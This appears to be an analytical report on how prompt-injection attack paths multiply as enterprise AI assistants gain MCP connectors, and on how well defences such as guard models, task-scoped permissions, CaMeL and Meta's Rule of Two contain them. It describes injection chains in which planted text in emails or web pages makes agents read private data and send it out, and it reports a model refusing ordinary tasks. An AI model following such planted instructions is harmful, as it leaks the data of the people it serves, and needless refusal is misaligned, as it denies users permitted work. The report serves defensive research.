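PromptArmor works in AI security and advertises its benchmark as achieving the highest success rates against leading models, so it has a reason to prefer attacks that work. The differences between the top models are also small compared with the margins of error. These are plus or minus 4.2 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra, too wide to establish which is harder to attack.

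## Why exposure grows with each new connection

A robust model lowers the chance that any one attack works, but it doesn't limit the number of ways an attacker can reach a company's data through its assistant. That number can rise even if the model stays the same.

The argument that exposure grows with deployment has five premises:

1. A new connector gives an assistant another source, store or exit.
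2. One assistant joins all its connectors, so text from any source can affect what it takes from any store and sends through any exit.
3. The number of possible attack paths is therefore the number of sources times the number of stores times the number of exits.
4. Tests cover only some of these paths.
5. Companies change their deployments faster than they retest them.

If all five premises are true, a company that keeps adding connectors builds up attack paths that nobody has tested. But each is open to objection.

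### Counting the paths

Suppose the manufacturer gives its sales staff their own assistant. It has two sources, because it reads enquiries from the website's contact form and searches the public web. It can open three stores: the customer database, the price calculations and the contract archive. It has two exits, because it can request web addresses and show pictures in its answers. An attacker could combine any source with any store and any exit, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible paths.

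The sales staff then ask for a connection that lets the assistant read their mailbox and send emails from it. Like the purchasing mailbox, theirs is a source, a store and an exit, so the assistant now has 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 possible paths.

Only one of the 24 new paths uses the mailbox alone. In that path, an email makes the assistant send out other emails. The other 23 combine the mailbox with something the assistant already had. An administrator who reviewed the mailbox connector by itself would probably find only the first.

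A connector that fills a single role adds fewer paths.

| What the assistant gains | Sources | Stores | Exits | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Personnel files | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Customers' product reviews | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| The ability to post on the company's public forum | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| The mailbox | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

A new store adds one path for every existing pair of a source and an exit, so the same connector adds more paths to an assistant that already has many connections. For example, an assistant with three sources, four stores and no exit has no complete path, but adding its first exit creates 12.

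Doubling all three counts multiplies the number of paths by eight. This growth is fast but not exponential, which would require each new connector to multiply the total by the same factor.

The count also doesn't measure how much data is at risk. Adding the mailbox tripled the number of paths but only increased the assistant's stores from three to four. A path to the price calculations counts the same as a path to last year's holiday greetings.

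### Connectors that add no path

Some connectors, such as one to a published parts catalogue, give an attacker nothing.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, measured how many MCP servers could supply a link in an attack path. The researchers collected 1,360 servers with a total of 12,230 tools from public listings, and looked for tools that fetch outside text, read private data or send text out over a network. These categories correspond closely to sources, stores and exits.

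A language model first classified each tool from its description, and three reviewers checked the results. This left 5,666 tools that looked risky. The researchers then had Cursor, an AI coding application, run the tools to see whether they did what their descriptions suggested. They confirmed that 1,062 did, or 8.7% of all the tools classified.

| What the tool can do | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
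|---|---|---|
| Fetch text from outside | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send text out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

(The published subtotals for servers add up to 368, not 370, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

The finding that 73% of the servers supplied no confirmed link is good evidence for the objection. The true share is probably lower, because many servers were hard to test. About 30% needed accounts with outside services that were hard to get, and others needed a complicated setup to run. The researchers confirmed that only three of 54 communication and email servers could bring in outside text, which seems low for products that mostly carry other people's messages.

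Companies also don't choose connectors at random from a public list. Pluto Security examined the MCP servers installed on its customers' computers and found that 82% of installations were of servers that normally take in text written by other people, such as emails, support tickets and search results. It also found that 31% could reach code or data and 97% sent data off the machine. The 97% figure probably includes ordinary traffic between a server and the service it connects to, so an outsider may not be able to use many of those connections to get data out.

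The figures of 82% of installations and 9% of listed servers differ partly because they use different definitions. Another plausible reason is that the connectors people want most are the ones that read what other people write. The first premise doesn't hold for all connectors, but it is probably true of most of the ones that companies install.

### One assistant or several

The multiplication assumes that one assistant can use everything. If the manufacturer gave the mailbox to a second assistant that could open nothing else, the first would keep its 12 paths and the second would have one, for a total of 13 instead of 36. But the sales staff presumably wanted the connection so that the assistant could look up a customer's prices while answering that customer's email, and neither assistant could do both.

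Pluto's figures suggest that many companies are closer to the separated arrangement than the argument implies. The median organisation ran 288 different MCP servers across its employees' computers, but the median computer ran three. Three servers can make at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths, which happens when each is a source, a store and an exit. An assistant's built-in tools may add more. If one assistant had all 288 servers, split equally into 96 sources, 96 stores and 96 exits, it would have 884,736 paths. A typical company's total is the sum of many small products, at least until it replaces its employees' separate assistants with one that serves everybody.

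Separation can fail, however, when agents recruit one another, as ServiceNow's did by default, or share memory. A count of paths therefore has to include the links between agents as well as each agent's connectors.

Connecting systems can also move data without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models on 147 tasks that involved several MCP servers, and found that credentials crossed from one system into another while the agents did what users had asked. In its opening example, an agent moves a project to another folder, and the project's production credentials end up where the original access controls no longer apply. The new location may be open to more people or to another assistant, though nothing has been stolen yet.

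Accidental leaks of this kind can happen without a source. Connecting the mailbox to the sales assistant raises the number of possible routes from a store to an exit from 6 (3 stores × 2 exits) to 12 (4 stores × 3 exits).

### One control and many paths

Because the paths multiply, removing one exit closes many of them at once, so the manufacturer doesn't need 36 separate fixes. If the sales assistant stops showing pictures, it has two exits instead of three, and 12 of its 36 paths close.

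A control can also limit which tools an assistant can use for each task. In a small experiment in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a router (a program that selects tools) gave an agent only about 2.4 tools per task. Attacks succeeded in none of 108 runs, compared with 14.8% in the ordinary setup. This was because the tools the attacker needed were usually unavailable, not because the model had become better at resisting attacks.

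The experiment used one agent and six tasks, so the zero is weak evidence of how such a control would perform elsewhere. The router can also be attacked. One based on a language model selected a malicious tool in all 39 tasks when the tool's description contained an order to always select it. Two gentler descriptions never worked. *Beyond Plain MCP* therefore advises against treating a router's choice as permission to use a tool.

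The objection is partly right, because a single fix can block every path that shares an exit. But if that fix fails, all of those paths can reopen. Microsoft's restrictions on images in Copilot failed more than once, and each failure could again let data leak from every store that Copilot could read.

### Testing components instead of paths

The same reasoning weakens the premise that testing can't keep up with new connections. Running 20 pairs of clean and poisoned runs on each of the 36 paths would take 1,440 runs for one wording of the attack, and 14,400 for ten wordings. That is too many to do by hand, but software could perhaps do them.

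But the sales assistant's 36 paths come from only ten roles: three sources, four stores and three exits. Testers can check some of these separately. If a fixed rule prevents the chat window from loading outside pictures, one good test of that rule covers all 12 paths that use pictures. The work of testing fixed rules grows with the number of sources, stores and exits added together, which is much smaller than the number multiplied together.

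This doesn't work for anything that depends on the model's judgement. A model might refuse to send a price list to an address it found on a web page, yet send the same list when an apparent customer asks for it by email. Testers have to try the combination to find that out.

### Whether the possible paths work

The tools that Zhao and colleagues confirmed could form about 37.6 million different chains (487 × 406 × 190). That is too many to test, and nobody would install all the servers. The researchers built ten chains from popular tools. Nine randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server.

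In each test, a user asked Cursor to fetch outside content, such as a web page. The content included instructions to read private data and send it to the researchers. The researchers tried each chain ten times and counted it as working if the data arrived at least once.

By that standard, nine of the ten chains worked, though only 36 of the 100 individual attempts got data out. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the contents through Gmail, worked eight times. The Microsoft 365 chain worked three times.

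The chain that never worked fetched a web page, read entries from a work-planning board and had to publish them as folder names in someone's music collection. Zhao and colleagues think it failed because the tools had so little to do with one another. If they are right, many of the paths in a simple count are close to useless, while paths that resemble ordinary work are much more likely to function. The sales mailbox creates paths that resemble ordinary work, since the assistant's job is to read emails, look things up and reply.

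The model also made a large difference. The researchers tried the Gmail chain in five applications, with three wordings in each and five attempts per wording. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, but 53 of 75 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A company can't assume that a test result carries over when it puts the same model into another product. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks on GPT-4.1 worked in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but in none of 15 in the chat application Cherry Studio. GPT-4.1 is an exception to their conclusion that a model behaves similarly in different applications.

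The path may still be open despite the 75 failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues used only three fixed wordings, while contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could revise theirs and sometimes succeeded against Sonnet 4.5.

The study shows that ordinary tools, none of them malicious, can be combined to steal data. The researchers chose the combinations themselves and tested no company's deployment, so the study doesn't show how many companies have such a combination. They also set the applications to run every tool without asking the user. They cite usage figures from Anthropic suggesting that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones allow this. So the setting is realistic for a sizeable minority of users, but a user who checked each step might have stopped some of the attacks.

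### Pynt's 9%, 52% and 92%

The best-known figures on combined connectors come from Pynt, a company that sells security for APIs (interfaces that let programs use one another). Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* puts the share of high-risk setups at 9% with one MCP server, 52% with three and 92% with ten.

VentureBeat wrongly reported the last figure as a "92% probability of exploitation", which would mean that attackers succeed against nearly every company with ten servers. Pynt (2025) had already made the same error in its press release, where it wrote that a single server carries a "9% exploitation risk".

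Yosef examined a much narrower question. He took 281 popular setups from public documentation and open-source software and checked whether each had a sensitive capability, such as opening files or running code, and whether it took in text from untrusted sources. He called a setup high-risk if it did both. Neither check covers whether data can get out, whether the model would follow an attacker's instructions or whether anyone has tried an attack. Pynt demonstrated attacks on a few combinations, including an email connector paired with a tool that runs code, but these don't show how often such attacks succeed.

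The growth from 9% to 92% needs explaining too. If each server had an independent 9% chance of being high-risk, the chance that at least one of ten was high-risk would be

1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61%

The rest has to come from combinations in which one server takes in untrusted text and another has the sensitive capability. Pynt's published shares make it possible to calculate how much these add. According to the press release, 72% of servers had a sensitive capability, 13% took in untrusted text and 9% did both, which leaves 24% that did neither. If someone picks *n* servers at random, the chance that the set includes both traits is

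1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

Here 0.87ⁿ is the chance that no server takes in untrusted text, and 0.28ⁿ is the chance that none has a sensitive capability. Subtracting both terms double-counts the sets in which no server has either trait, so the last term adds those sets back once.

For ten servers, this gives 75%. To get 92%, one has to read the three shares as separate groups: 72% of servers with only a sensitive capability, 13% with only untrusted text, 9% with both and 6% with neither. The formula then becomes

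1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% chances | Combinations, shares as Pynt words them | Combinations, shares as separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% | 92% |

The last column matches all of Pynt's figures. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Yosef didn't disclose his formula, so the match isn't proof, but a coincidence is very unlikely. Either Pynt described its shares misleadingly, or it treated overlapping groups as separate and overstated the growth.

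In both cases, the figures for systems with several servers almost certainly come from a calculation rather than from observing real systems. Pynt's press release suggests the opposite by stating that 52% of three-server systems "were found to be at high risk".

Real users don't pick servers at random. A programmer's three servers might all handle code, while a salesperson's might include email, chat and the customer database. The result also depends heavily on the share of servers with each trait. With Pluto's shares for installed servers, three random picks would have about a 67% chance of including both a server that takes in outsiders' text and one that reaches code or data. Pynt's shares, read as worded, give a 33% chance of including both of the traits Pynt uses.

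Pynt's figures rise steeply and then flatten, because they measure the share of setups that contain a risky combination, which can't exceed 100%. They therefore don't show that the threat "compounds exponentially", as VentureBeat puts it, although the number of paths inside a setup can keep rising after the share levels off. The qualitative part of Pynt's argument still holds, and the multiplication of sources, stores and exits also supports it: reviewing servers one at a time will miss many of the risky combinations. Rapid7, another security company, similarly warns that chaining tools can widen access unintentionally.

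### How fast companies add connectors

The supply of connectors has grown quickly. The official MCP registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers between 30 April and 28 July 2026 (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). The registry was less than a year old, so some of the new entries may be older servers that developers had only just listed.

Wider searches find more MCP-related projects and addresses. By June 2026, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) had collected 78,302 projects that may be MCP servers for *MCP-Eco*, though they haven't measured how many are. Padilla cites a May 2026 estimate by the internet-scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses online.

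These totals don't measure how many connectors companies use, but Pluto's monitoring comes closer to doing so. In four customer environments, the number of different MCP servers on employees' computers grew by 72% to 98% between May and August 2026, a pace that would double the number every three to four months. Four customers of one security company may not be typical, and some of the growth could have come from monitoring more computers.

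Much of this happens without anyone's approval. Pluto reports that organisations run far more servers than their inventories show, and that employees installed most of them and nobody has reviewed them since. An employee can often add a server by pasting a short block of settings into an assistant. This can start a new program with access to the employee's files and credentials, although it feels to the employee like switching on a feature. A security team that counts paths from its official inventory will therefore undercount them.

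The path calculation depends on which connectors are connected to the same assistant, and there is little data on that. Tounoussi and colleagues gathered 9,200 declarations of MCP servers from the configuration files of public software projects, but left the question of which servers appear together for future research. Even an answer to that question would cover only what programmers had configured, which may differ from what their assistants use, and it would leave out most office workers.

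### Connectors that change after a test

A deployment can change even if nobody adds anything to it, because developers keep updating its connectors. Kraishan compared successive versions of registry servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same, so an installed client would have received no obvious sign of it.

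Bharti reported much lower rates of change. About three-quarters of registry entries never changed during the 89 days he studied, and only 11.9% changed within 30 days. The two studies mostly agree when changes are measured as a share of the whole registry. Kraishan looked only at servers with more than one version, and the 4,547 that changed are 21% of the whole registry in his snapshot.

Bharti also found that the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. Because the same few servers change repeatedly, extrapolating from the daily rate of change overestimates how many servers will change. It gives 36% within 30 days, three times the share he measured.

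Neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) did compare tools and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of servers' original tools and removed another 22.1%. Most such changes probably don't open an attack path. Correcting the spelling in a tool's description is harmless, but an update that lets a read-only tool post comments creates a new way for data to leave, and the registry entry could stay the same.

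A server can disappear before a tester finishes reporting on it. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one scan, and 193 of them were missing from the next scan three days later. Many of these may have been temporary servers that developers set up for a trial.

### How often companies retest

In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% did so only once, and roughly a third had no process for assessing them.

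So about three in five organisations either check an AI tool once or never check it. They don't test changes made to a connector after any first check, so the fifth premise holds for them. It is less certain for the 40% that check "periodically", which could mean every month or every second year. The survey also covers AI tools in general, and an assessment might be a questionnaire sent to the vendor. The report appeared in January 2026, before the growth that Pluto and Bharti measured.

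Suppose a company reviews its MCP servers every quarter. If it starts with 288 and the number grows at the slowest rate Pluto observed, it will have about 207 new servers by the next review. If the original servers change as often as those in the registry, the entries for about 55 of them will have changed too. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different populations, and a company's internal servers don't appear in the registry at all. But new connections would outnumber changed ones by almost four to one, so a company with limited time to retest should probably start with the servers its employees have just connected.

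## How far defences can stop the growth

Paths multiply because one assistant connects every source to every store and every exit. If a company could reliably remove one of the three, or stop outsiders' text from influencing the assistant's actions, it could add connectors without adding paths that work. The manufacturer could then connect its procurement assistant to whatever the buyers asked for.

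Several kinds of defence are meant to stop exposure from growing with deployment. They differ in how well they resist attackers who study them and in how much of the buyers' work they prevent.

### Models trained to resist injection

Training lowers the chance that an outsider's text changes what the assistant does, but it leaves every source, store and exit in place. It puts little burden on the manufacturer, because the vendor does the training and the assistant keeps all its tasks. However, a cautious model may refuse harmless work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks in a test environment built around injection attacks. They suspect that the model associated the environment with attacks, so it might refuse much less in a real office.

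Published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 defences, some based on training and others on prompts or filters. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The team used programs that revised each attack based on its result, and also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Attacks on most of the defences succeeded over 90% of the time.

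One of the 12 defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks on this defence succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a check that the system required before the model could do the user's task. Repeating the request didn't help, because the model was still trying to carry it out.

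Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so an ordinary supplier would do worse than they did. Some of the defences were also meant to stop hostile users rather than malicious text from outsiders. The models have improved since then. By autumn 2026, attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

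Kurakin's team, at Google DeepMind, tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They built an attacker out of many AI agents, which worked in teams, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. The actions were harmless, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. In one scenario, a user was booking a tutoring session and the attacker tried to make the assistant log someone's vital signs.

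Even the most robust models followed some of the planted instructions, and every model's resistance fell when a more capable model ran the attack. This suggests that a company can't count on better models to solve the problem, because attackers get better models too. The results don't measure how often a finished product would leak data, because the team had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, and a model that logs vital signs on a stranger's instructions might still refuse to send out a contract.

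### Guard models

A guard model checks a tool's output before it reaches the assistant, and withholds the output if it looks like an attack. If the guard works, the source stays connected but the hostile text doesn't reach the assistant.

Dingeto and Leeney built a guard called AgentRedGuard alongside their benchmark, AgentRedBench. The guard is a small classifier that checks a typical tool result in about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They tested it on scenarios where an attack had already succeeded at least once against the model in question.

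| Model | Attack success without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9% | 10.9% |

The guard cut attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points. It raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless tool results and one on 404 synthetic ones (0.2%).

The same researchers built the benchmark and the guard, and they trained the guard on attacks recorded in the benchmark. To check that it hadn't simply memorised those attacks, they tested it on four integrations left out of the training, where it caught 99.2% of 133 attacks. They also tested it on attacks written by other companies' models, and it caught 85.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 90.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

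A more serious limitation is that the comparison in the table replayed the same attacks with the guard switched on, and nobody rewrote an attack after the guard caught it. Dingeto and Leeney chose a small classifier partly because these attacks share surface features, such as fake audit-log entries and web domains with "compliance" in the name. A supplier who knew this could leave those features out. The cut of 75 to 77 points is therefore a fair estimate only for attackers who don't know about the guard or don't adapt to it.

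Other guards did far worse on the same attacks. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught none of them, and the best of the four open-source alternatives caught 9.8% while raising false alarms on 13.6% of the realistic harmless results. None of these guards had been trained on attacks in tool results. AgentRedGuard might do as badly on a kind of attack missing from its training.

The guard can make the deployment less useful by withholding genuine information. It raised no false alarms in 110 cases, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%. If the purchasing mailbox receives 1,000 emails a day, the guard could be withholding up to 27 genuine ones. A supplier's real notice of a new billing address is the sort of email it might mistake for an attack.

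Anthropic combines two such layers in the Auto Mode of products such as Claude Cowork. According to The Decoder, one scans incoming data for hidden instructions and the other blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. These added safeguards stopped every attack on Claude Opus 5 in its browser tests. NVIDIA's red team has a lower opinion of model-based checks in general. It routinely got past them, sometimes by building up to a request over a long conversation, and found that an attacker with enough time and skill can defeat nearly all current models.

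### Permissions granted for each task

Training and guards are meant to stop an attack from working, while task-based permissions limit what a successful attack can reach. An assistant without the credential for the contract archive can't leak contracts from it, even if an attacker misleads it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested a system that works out permissions from the user's request. A separate classifier reads the request and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The agent gets only the predicted permissions that its department's role also allows. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page of internal documentation could read the documentation and do nothing else.

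To measure the effect, Noyan gave each permission a weight for how dangerous it is. Four permissions, including reading the company database, count three points each. Eight count two points and three count one. An agent that holds everything therefore has a score of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

On average, the system withheld 26.15 of the 31 points, or 84.4%. The classifier unnecessarily permitted only about half a point per task, so nearly all of the rest was needed.

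The 84.4% reduction is measured against an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task. Many companies already limit permissions by role, which alone removed 27.9%. Task-based permissions then removed 17.5 of the remaining 22.35 points, or 78.3%, which is the fairer figure for a company with sensible role limits.

Both percentages also count withholding permissions that a task needed as a success. This happened in 23% of the test tasks, which would have failed or required someone to grant more access. Noyan had decided in advance that a company could realistically enforce the system only if it kept this rate below 10%, with a precision of at least 0.90. No version met that standard.

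A language model wrote the tasks, which were 600 requests for a fictional software company with six departments. In a separate step, a model labelled the permissions each request needed, and a human reviewer checked 60 of them. The evaluation used 100 of the requests, all legitimate, so it measured how far exposure fell but did not test the system against attacks. Noyan (2026) acknowledged in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an attacker who can influence the task description can get the classifier to grant more permissions, up to the limit for the role. For example, a supplier could do this through an email that a buyer pastes into the request.

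For the procurement assistant, the benefit depends on the task. To tell a buyer which contracts expire in June, the assistant needs the archive but not the mailbox or the web, so it would receive no new outside email and have no obvious way to send data out. To write a reply to the steel supplier, it needs the mailbox, the archive and the draft folder, so it gets all three and the attack path remains.

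Narrower permissions would help here. In Noyan's test, the single permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted excess, because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. The manufacturer could split access to its archive by supplier. Drafting a reply would still work, but comparing the offer with a competitor's price in the draft would need a second permission. A classifier would have to work out from the request when the buyer wanted such a comparison.

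Task-based permissions are still the most direct answer to the argument that exposure grows with deployment. If they work, a new connector adds exposure paths only to the tasks that use it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, targets the link between a source and the assistant's choice of action. It develops an idea of Willison's from 2023, which was to split the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the steel supplier's email, the steps would be roughly these:

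1. A planning model sees the buyer's request but not the email. It writes a short program: open the email, extract the new price and date, look up the steel supplier's contract, and draft a reply.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the price and date from the email.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, fixed rules check those records and allow or refuse the call.

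If the email contains an instruction to open a competitor's contract, the instruction has no effect, however the supplier words it, because the planning model never reads the email. This is a major advantage of CaMeL over trained models and guards, which an attacker can keep testing with new wordings until one gets through.

The supplier can still affect the values the reading model extracts. For example, if the program takes the reply address from the body of the email, the supplier chooses the address. The rules in the fourth step have to catch this.

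Rahman and Kim tested a simplified version of CaMeL on a small model. None of the 210 attack runs leaked the secret, and nine out of ten summaries of harmless pages were still good. They call this a favourable case for the defence, because the plan for summarising a page doesn't depend on what the page contains. With SecAlign, a published training defence, the same model leaked the secret in 32.5% of runs with reworded attacks, no better than the 21.2% without any defence.

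CaMeL protection reduces task completion more when the work is harder. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, with several agents working together. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the planning model has to write code to handle data it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

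They also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. One agent fetched the text and a coordinating agent summarised it, and neither obeyed the instruction. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data out.

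The procurement assistant has the same structure, since its email agent passes requests to a second agent that looks up contracts. The remedy, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the next planning model receives only the instructions. It reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. Across 949 attacks on each model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

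These attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no protection, so the zero alone is weak evidence of how the system would fare against a determined attacker. The design is better evidence. However, the tests covered only whether an outsider could make the system take an unplanned action, and included no rules about data. A planned reply to the steel supplier could still contain a competitor's price, and only a rule about who may see that price would prevent this.

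The procurement assistant could no longer handle open-ended tasks. A buyer couldn't say "deal with this email" and leave the assistant to work out what the supplier wants. The planning model could write plans in advance for a price rise, a late delivery and an unpaid invoice, and the email's content could determine which plan the software followed, but there would be no plan for a request that nobody had thought of.

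### Checking plans and tool calls

Later designs try to make this approach stricter or reduce its drawbacks. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any of it runs. If the manufacturer required a buyer to approve each email before it went out, CaMeLoT would reject a plan without that step and return it to the planning model for repair. It also rejects some safe plans because it has to simplify loops in the program.

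Other systems let the agent plan as it goes but check each tool call. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks where data came from by looking for copied passages. It refused at least one step in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and it missed data that the agent had rewritten. An email assistant routinely rewrites text, so a check for copied passages would probably miss the leaks that matter, and annoy buyers by blocking harmless work.

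Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a better balance between security and usefulness in *PACE*. Their defence checks each call against both what the user authorised and where the data came from, and agents lost at most three points of usefulness across eight benchmarks. In a small test with an adaptive attacker, none of 30 attacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11%. The version they tested could restore some calls that one of its two checks had blocked, so their formal guarantee doesn't fully apply to it. The check for copied secrets doesn't cover paraphrases, translations or secrets split into pieces.

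### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a rule that needs no new technology. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

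Meta's rule closely resembles Willison's three conditions, but its third property also covers changes inside the company, such as deleting a file. The procurement assistant could follow the rule in three ways.

| What the manufacturer removes | What the assistant can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Search contracts and email colleagues | Read suppliers' emails, or contracts that suppliers wrote |
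| Private data | Answer suppliers from the published delivery terms | Use contracts or past correspondence |
| Unsupervised action | Read emails, search contracts and write drafts | Reply to suppliers overnight |

Only the last option keeps the assistant useful, and the manufacturer already does something close to it. But having a buyer approve each email satisfies the rule only if data can't leave any other way. The chat window and the link previews also contact outside servers, and nobody approves those requests.

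Meta also allows an agent to change what it can access during a session. The assistant could look up steel prices on the web, then lose its web access permanently before it opens the contracts. A new session has to begin with a fresh context window, so that no hostile text carries over. A fresh context window wouldn't be enough for the procurement assistant, because its agents share a memory. Text saved from a supplier's email on Monday could affect a session on Thursday that seems to have no untrustworthy input.

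How a company applies such a rule makes a large difference to how much legitimate work it blocks. Noyan tested similar bans on dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. When the bans covered everything a department was allowed to do, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments. Only one in 57 of the blocked tasks used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests stepping in only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

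Meta's rule stops new connectors from completing a path unattended, however many there are, but someone has to approve more actions as connectors are added. Meta concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as background work where stopping for approval is disruptive. It also warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user approves an action without reading the warning.

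### Limits on outgoing traffic

A company that blocks all outgoing connections except those on a short list directly removes routes by which data could leave. The procurement assistant could no longer check prices on unlisted websites, preview links or show pictures from outside, but the buyers could probably do their work without these features.

Attackers who adapt look for a permitted route, such as Bing and Teams in the attacks on Copilot, or the chat itself in NVIDIA's tests. A short list of permitted single-purpose destinations is much safer than a list that includes a large company's whole domain.

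Email is harder to defend because the assistant's job is to answer suppliers. Allowing replies only to the sender's address would stop an attacker who plants a different address, but not the steel supplier, who is both the attacker and the legitimate recipient. Something has to check the content of each reply to keep a competitor's price from reaching that supplier.

### Human approval

That check often falls to the buyer. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise*, warns that approving a message before it goes out doesn't undo the agent's access to sensitive records or prevent those records from leaking by another permitted route, as in the ReLeak file attack.

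Approval also works only if the reviewer can see what is wrong. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A buyer who sees only a draft with a price in it may not know that the price came from a competitor's contract. A note saying that the draft used that contract would make the mistake obvious, and could be generated from the records CaMeL keeps about each value. Zhang and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details of an action, so an agent can't get approval for one email and then send a different one.

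Approving the assistant's drafts takes the buyer's time, and each connector that lets the assistant act adds to that work. A buyer might read ten drafts a day carefully, but with 200 they would probably approve them out of habit. OpenAI also says that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push staff towards unsupervised tools, which would create exposure that the company doesn't know about.

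### Unsolved but tolerable

Few of the companies that build agents claim that prompt injection will disappear. In December 2025, OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be eliminated and compared it to scams and social engineering, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault's report from a security conference, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Meta calls it a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. In November 2026, Kurakin's team reached a similar conclusion about the strongest models.

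Most of these companies also argue that careful design can make agents safe enough to use. OpenAI tells companies to assume that anything an agent reads may be hostile, and to judge a deployment by the harm still possible once its controls are in place. It compares the problem to scams. Companies employ people who sometimes fall for scams, so they limit what one deceived employee can do. Fox News reports that Anthropic and Google have also argued for building controls into the system's design. All of these companies sell agents, so they have an interest in finding the remaining risk acceptable, but NVIDIA's red team and the academic work on CaMeL support a similar conclusion.

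The two positions are compatible, since one is about models and the other about the systems around them. The disagreement is over how much useful work a safe design allows. Kurakin and colleagues found that more capable models make more effective attackers, while Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such models tend to lose less usefulness under CaMeL's restrictions. Together, these findings favour design over training. A more capable attacker gains nothing against a planning model that never reads the email, although guards, reading models and tired buyers can still be persuaded.

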